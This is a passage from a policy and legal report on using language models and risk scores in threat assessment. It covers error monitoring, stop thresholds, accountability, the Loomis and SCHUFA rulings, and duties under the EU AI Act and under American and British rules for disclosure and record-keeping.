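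Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring abilities that several tasks share, such as summarising, instead of monitoring each task separately. Suppose a team uses one model to summarise interviews, police logs and school reports. The team normally finds 2 serious omissions a month in each kind of summary, and this month it finds 5 in each. For any one task, chance alone would produce 5 or more in about one month in 20, so the team might not react. But the total across the three tasks has risen from 6 to 15, and chance would produce a total that high less than once in 500 months. The cause might be something the tasks have in common, such as files that have grown too long for the model.

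Software can do some of this checking. Kellogg and colleagues suggest having a second model screen all the output and people review what it flags. The second model also needs testing, especially because models that check clinical notes tend to overlook missing information. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the output it did not flag.

The agency should count errors separately for each group it has reason to worry about, using altered copies of old files as well as current cases. The same rule about sample sizes applies, so a group with 20 test cases and no misses could still have a true miss rate of about 14%.

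Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the people it classified as high risk went on to reoffend. In Dane County, when the judge saw the recommendation, they went against it about 25% of the time. Neither rate shows how many of the overrides were right. There is good reason to look at the cases when the override rate suddenly rises or falls, or when a reviewer has not overruled the model in months.

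The agency should write down the conditions for stopping before launch, because afterwards staff will depend on the tool and managers will have a budget to defend. The thresholds below are only examples:

| What the agency monitors | When it stops using the model |
|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Reviewers miss more than 3 of 60 serious errors |
| Comparison with unaided work | Assessors do worse with the model than without it on the test cases |
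| Model version | The vendor has changed the model and the new version has not passed the fixed test |
| Errors by group | The model omits reassuring facts clearly more often for one group |
| Time for checking | Reviewers exceed their caseload limit for two weeks in a row |
| Overrides | The rate halves or doubles and nobody can explain why |

Someone must have the authority to act on these conditions without waiting for the vendor to agree. The team must also be able to work without the model. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI, since people who have lost the skill cannot easily take the work back. For a threat assessment team, this could mean handling one case in ten from the original file alone. If the team picks those cases at random, it can also use them to measure how well its assessors judge without the model.

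## Recording, disclosing and answering for the decision

If a judgment proves wrong, the assessor who signed it is the easiest person to blame. But when the judgment draws on a language model, other people also shape it. The agency chose the tool, a vendor usually wrote the instructions and built the software that feeds files to the model, and another company may have developed the model.

| Party | What it controls | How others can hold it to account |
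|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The final judgment and the care taken in checking | Professional discipline, questioning in court |
| Agency | The choice of tool, caseloads, training, rules on overruling | Lawsuits, inspectorates, data protection authorities |
| Vendor | The instructions, the way files reach the model, the display | Contracts, product liability |
| Model developer | Training, updates, built-in safeguards | Contracts, regulators, lawsuits |

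One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI developed the model that the Tumbler Ridge attacker used and also assessed her account, and the families' lawsuits concern both.

Suppose police search the home of Hale, the invented warehouse worker, because a summary mentioned his shotgun but left out his statement that he had sold it. If the vendor's software never gave the interview to the model, much of the fault lies with the vendor. If the agency gave assessors two minutes to check each summary, its managers share the blame. If the assessor had plenty of time and a link to the interview but never opened it, the assessor is at fault too. Nobody can tell these cases apart without a record of what the model received and what the assessor did.

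Hale might find it hard to recover anything from the vendor. A revised EU directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, so a search or several months of supervision would not qualify unless it caused one of these harms.

### The nearest human and the responsible professional

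In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for a failure in an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she says, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

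One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at handling such an emergency. An assessor who has read summaries for three years and then has to find an omission in a 400-page file is similarly out of practice.

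The opposing view is that a named, responsible professional is the best safeguard available. Someone whose licence and reputation depend on a judgment has a strong reason to read the file. The person assessed can also question that professional, whereas four organisations that share responsibility can each blame the others. A professional can refuse to sign, which a model's developer in another country has no opportunity to do.

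This view is persuasive when the professional has the time, information and authority to disagree. Child welfare screeners in Allegheny County largely had these, and they often resisted faulty scores. But fear of blame can make an assessor too ready to accept high ratings.

An agency could require two signatures. The assessor would sign for the judgment in each case, and a named senior manager would sign for the tool, the test results and the caseload limit. If reviewers missed errors because they had only two minutes per summary, investigators would know who had approved that caseload. In the West Midlands case, the police watchdog is investigating the former chief constable as well as the member of staff who allegedly used the AI searches.

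### May a court use a secret score against someone?

The Wisconsin Supreme Court gave the best-known American answer in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the dismissed charges.

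A report prepared for sentencing gave Loomis high COMPAS scores for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, but warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway, and the judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation. Loomis received consecutive sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

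Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept the formula secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check what went into it. His report listed 21 questions and answers, such as how many times police had arrested him, and he had seen the same report as the judge. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account. The justices accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups rather than particular high-risk individuals, but thought a judge could allow for this. They held that using sex made the scores more accurate.

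The ruling sets limits on the use of a score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and may not treat it as the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must warn that:

- the developer keeps the weights secret;
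- the scores identify groups, not individuals;
- some studies suggest that the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin;
- its developer did not design it for sentencing.

Two justices agreed with the result but wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to explain the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. Abrahamson also wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers. In Abrahamson's view, the court "needed all the help it could get," but it had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

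*Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) argues that the court failed to protect the right to due process. The swapped formulas in OXREC produced wrong scores even from correct answers, so checking the inputs is not enough. Loomis had no way to look for an error of that kind.

The written warnings may not help much either, because a judge who learns that a score may be too high for minority defendants still doesn't know how much to lower it. The distinction between considering a score and relying on it is also hard to enforce. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's study did not mention the agent when they explained choices it had influenced, so a decision-maker's own account is weak evidence that a score made no difference. Loomis's judge may still have been right that COMPAS did not affect the sentence.

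### When does a suggestion count as the decision?

Under European data protection law, it matters how much the final decision depended on the score. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An agency might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each result, or by buying the score from another company.

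The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with the second possibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it disclosed her score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

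The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to applicants with poor scores. The CJEU also pointed out that SCHUFA's interpretation would leave people without an explanation. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it would not have made a decision, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

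Even when the score counts as an automated decision, the GDPR allows it if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The safeguards include letting the person have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling depends on a finding of fact about how banks behaved. The same score could therefore count as a decision for one customer and as advice for another. For example, a firm might sell ratings of threatening employees. Its rating is probably the decision if employers suspend 97 of every 100 people it rates "high", but probably not if they suspend 40 after making their own inquiries. The judges set no percentage, so the cases in between are uncertain.

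The SCHUFA ruling applies more directly to schools, employers and companies than to police, because the GDPR does not cover police work to prevent crime. A separate EU directive covers that work and sets its own limits on automated decisions. Spanish police do appear to draw strongly on a score, since they keep VioGén's automatic result about 95% of the time.

The test is also hard to apply in practice, because a person who receives a single suspension letter cannot know how often the employer follows the ratings. An agency could let that person find out by publishing how many people it rated "high" and what it then did with them.

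### What must an explanation contain?

An Austrian woman was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, reports that her score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this finding then asked what would count as such information.

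According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

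A company that wants to protect a trade secret, or data about someone else, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much of it the person requesting access may see. The CJEU also rejected national rules that normally refuse access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

These requirements are difficult to meet with a language model, which has no fixed formula and whose explanations of its own ratings may be inaccurate. Testing how changes to the file affect the rating is more promising. In Hale's case, an agency could run the model 20 times on the full file and 20 times without the email and the police log, which only repeat the manager's note. If the model rated Hale "high" in 17 of the first 20 runs and 6 of the second 20, the agency could tell him that repetition of a single remark had raised his rating. This would give him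 something specific to contest, though it would not fully explain how the model works. The agency should run the test while the same version of the model is available.

### What must agencies do under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others that it classes as high-risk. *Article 5.1(d)* bans systems that predict, solely from profiling or a personality assessment, whether a person will commit a crime. It does not ban systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime, if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the principle is that authorities should judge people on what they have done, not on what software predicts.

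A tool that rated every pupil's chance of committing murder from personality and family background would probably break this rule. One that helped an assessor weigh a pupil's written threat and his purchase of a weapon would be much less likely to break it, because it would also use his conduct. Cases with no clear conduct are harder to judge. If a model rates a quiet boy as dangerous because he is isolated and resentful, an assessor's signature may not be enough to make the use lawful.

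The Act's high-risk list includes tools that police use to assess a person's risk of offending, when the assessment is not based solely on profiling. It also includes tools for examining asylum claims and some that monitor employees' behaviour. A school assessing whether a pupil poses a threat, or an AI company reviewing its own users, does not clearly fit any of these categories, so two teams could do similar work with the same model under different rules.

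Vendors and regulators may also disagree about whether the Act exempts tools that summarise. It exempts some tools that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automatically evaluating a person's behaviour or reliability. A tool that puts documents in date order probably does not do that, but one that selects "the main concerns about Hale" may well.

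The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make it possible for people to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the necessary training, competence and authority, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the Act, explains that public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it.

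None of this sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors, so an agency's oversight could be weak even if its staff are trained and competent. Six months is also short for threat assessment, where a person may discover the file or commit violence a year later.

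*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed many of these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Older guides therefore give the wrong dates for them.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime from profiling or personality alone | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including law enforcement | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
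| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A system already on the market before December 2027 has to meet the duties earlier only if its design changes significantly. A police force could therefore buy a tool in November 2027 and use it unchanged for more than two and a half years before having to comply. Older systems that public authorities do not use have no final deadline. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside a product would count as a significant change, although a new model can alter the results more than any redesign of the screen.

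*Article 86* gives people the right to have the agency explain the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them, and the main elements of that decision. This part of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so people probably cannot use the right before then. In the meantime, the GDPR's rules on explanation apply to automated decisions that fall under them.

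### American and British rules

The United States has no general equivalent of these European rights. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum requiring federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, keep it under human oversight and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and their chief AI officers could grant waivers. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects. This resembles the SCHUFA test, but people cannot enforce the memorandum in court.

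State and local police largely make their own choices about AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* (2026) says that more than 18,000 American agencies must each decide whether to use it to write reports, mostly without the expertise to evaluate it. Some vendors claim time savings of 80% to 90%. An error in a report can last for years, because officers reread their reports to refresh their memories before they testify. The memo proposes that the Justice Department test such tools on behalf of all these agencies.

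California has stricter rules than most states for AI-assisted police reports. Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires a report written wholly or partly with AI to disclose this. An officer must sign the report to confirm that they have reviewed it and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which recordings the software drew on.

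Keeping the draft lets a defence lawyer compare it with the final report. If the draft contained an invented threat, its removal shows that the officer was checking, whereas its presence in the report suggests that they weren't. But the law concerns official reports, so it may not cover a rating or summary that an assessor reads and never files. It also doesn't require officers to write down what they remembered before they saw the draft.

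Britain's rules on automated decisions changed in February 2026, when the relevant provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Most such decisions are now lawful if the organisation tells the person affected about the decision and lets them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records, which many threat assessment files contain.

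British police may withhold these safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable. The quality of this review is crucial because the person affected may not know about it and so may be unable to supply missing facts.

### An officer who could not explain the lead

The American immigration agency ICE uses a Palantir tool called ELITE to find people it may deport. The tool combines government and commercial data, shows possible targets on a map and gives each address a confidence score. It estimates where someone lives, not whether they are violent, and there is no public evidence that it uses a language model.

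*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes an ICE officer's testimony in an Oregon court case. The officer said that a raid had followed an "ELITE lead" and compared ELITE to Google Maps, but did not know what data its recommendations were based on. Laperruque, who opposes letting AI create the grounds for police action, concludes that the tool's rating drove ICE's actions.

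The officer's testimony shows why naming a responsible human is not enough, although one officer's account cannot establish how ICE staff generally use the tool. The officer could answer for the choice to act on the lead, but could not tell the court whether the address came from last month's utility bill or a ten-year-old database. A threat assessor who knows only that "the system rated him high" likewise could not defend the rating or notice that it was out of date.

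### What belongs in the case record

A useful record lets someone who was not there reconstruct how the model affected the judgment. Here is how it might look for Hale:

| Item | Entry | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings, date and time | Whether the vendor has since changed it |
| Prompt | "Summarise the concerns about this person in 300 words" | Whether the wording invited a one-sided answer |
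| Sources | The note, email, police log and interview, as the model received them | Whether any document was missing or cut short |
| Output | The full text, including any earlier attempts | Whether the assessor kept asking until the answer suited them |
| Prior view | "Moderate. The remark may be about late orders." | What the assessor thought before seeing the output |
| Change | Raised to "high" 20 minutes later | Whether the model may have influenced the judgment |
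| Reason | "He has owned a shotgun" | Which fact made the difference, and whether the file supports it |

With this record, a reviewer could find the mistake in minutes. The model had received the interview in which Hale said he sold the gun. The summary left that out, and the assessor raised the rating because of the gun without checking the interview. West Midlands Police, which had no such record, took six weeks to give members of Parliament the correct source of one false sentence.

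Software can save the first four entries automatically. The assessor has to write the other three, which might take two minutes per case, or about 33 hours a year for a team that handles 1,000 cases. The prior view is the most valuable of these and the easiest to fake, so the software should lock it before showing the output. If an assessor's prior views are always "moderate", a supervisor should ask whether they are real.

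The vendor may withdraw a model within months, after which nobody can rerun the case on it. The agency should save the output, not just the instructions for recreating it. It should also keep evidence of any test it relied on when it approved that version.

A detailed record intrudes on people's privacy. It may contain health information, rumours and the names of people who spoke in confidence, and most of the people it describes will never hurt anyone. An agency could keep the full record until the time for appeals has passed, because deleting it earlier would protect the agency more than the person assessed. If the case is closed, the agency could then delete the record or remove the names.

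### What the person needs, and reasons to withhold it

Hale needs to know that a model played a part, which facts counted against him, what the rating means and what followed from it. If he learns only that he is "high risk", he can do little but deny it. If he learns that the rating depended on a shotgun, he can produce the receipt for its sale, and if he also learns that the "three reports" of a threat all go back to one remark, he can explain the remark. He also needs an appeal to someone with the power to change the result, who should start from the original file.

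The agency should keep a list of everyone who receives an assessment. If an appeal succeeds, the agency should ask each of them to correct or delete it. Correcting only the assessor's file would not help Hale much if the police log still reported "threats to staff".

There are good reasons to withhold some of this. Hale might retaliate against Tom, who heard the remark, or Priya, who passed it on. Leaving out their names may not protect them, because in a small warehouse the wording alone could reveal who spoke. The file may also contain a victim's address or a relative's medical history, which Hale does not need in order to answer the allegation.

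Telling people too early that they are being assessed can also be dangerous, because someone planning an attack might hide a weapon or act sooner. This risk justifies a delay, but less so once police have visited or the team has closed the case. The agency should set a date to reconsider the secrecy, because without one a two-week delay can easily become permanent.

Agencies sometimes argue that people would learn to avoid detection if they knew how a tool worked. This is a serious concern about disclosing the thresholds of a system that screens messages, since a user could keep rewording a threat until it passed. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the facts of one person's case. Hale cannot change what he said in March, and researchers have already published the TRAP-18's warning behaviours.

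Trade secrecy is the weakest reason for withholding information from the person being assessed. A vendor's commercial interest in its prompt or software has no bearing on how dangerous Hale is, and an agency can make the right to show both to a court a condition of buying. The approach in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling would also suit confidential witnesses. The agency gives everything to an independent authority or judge, who decides how much the person can safely see. Someone who knows how language models fail should advise the judge, or the judge will have as much trouble questioning the rating as the Wisconsin justices had with COMPAS.

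This only works if the court knows that software played a part, because a judge can't weigh the danger to a witness against a defendant's right to reply if the police have left the model out of the file. A Chicago police training presentation on facial recognition advised officers: "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." Laperruque describes cases in which police stopped drivers because AI had flagged their travel or finances, and the real reason came out only through the drivers' own inquiries or court proceedings.
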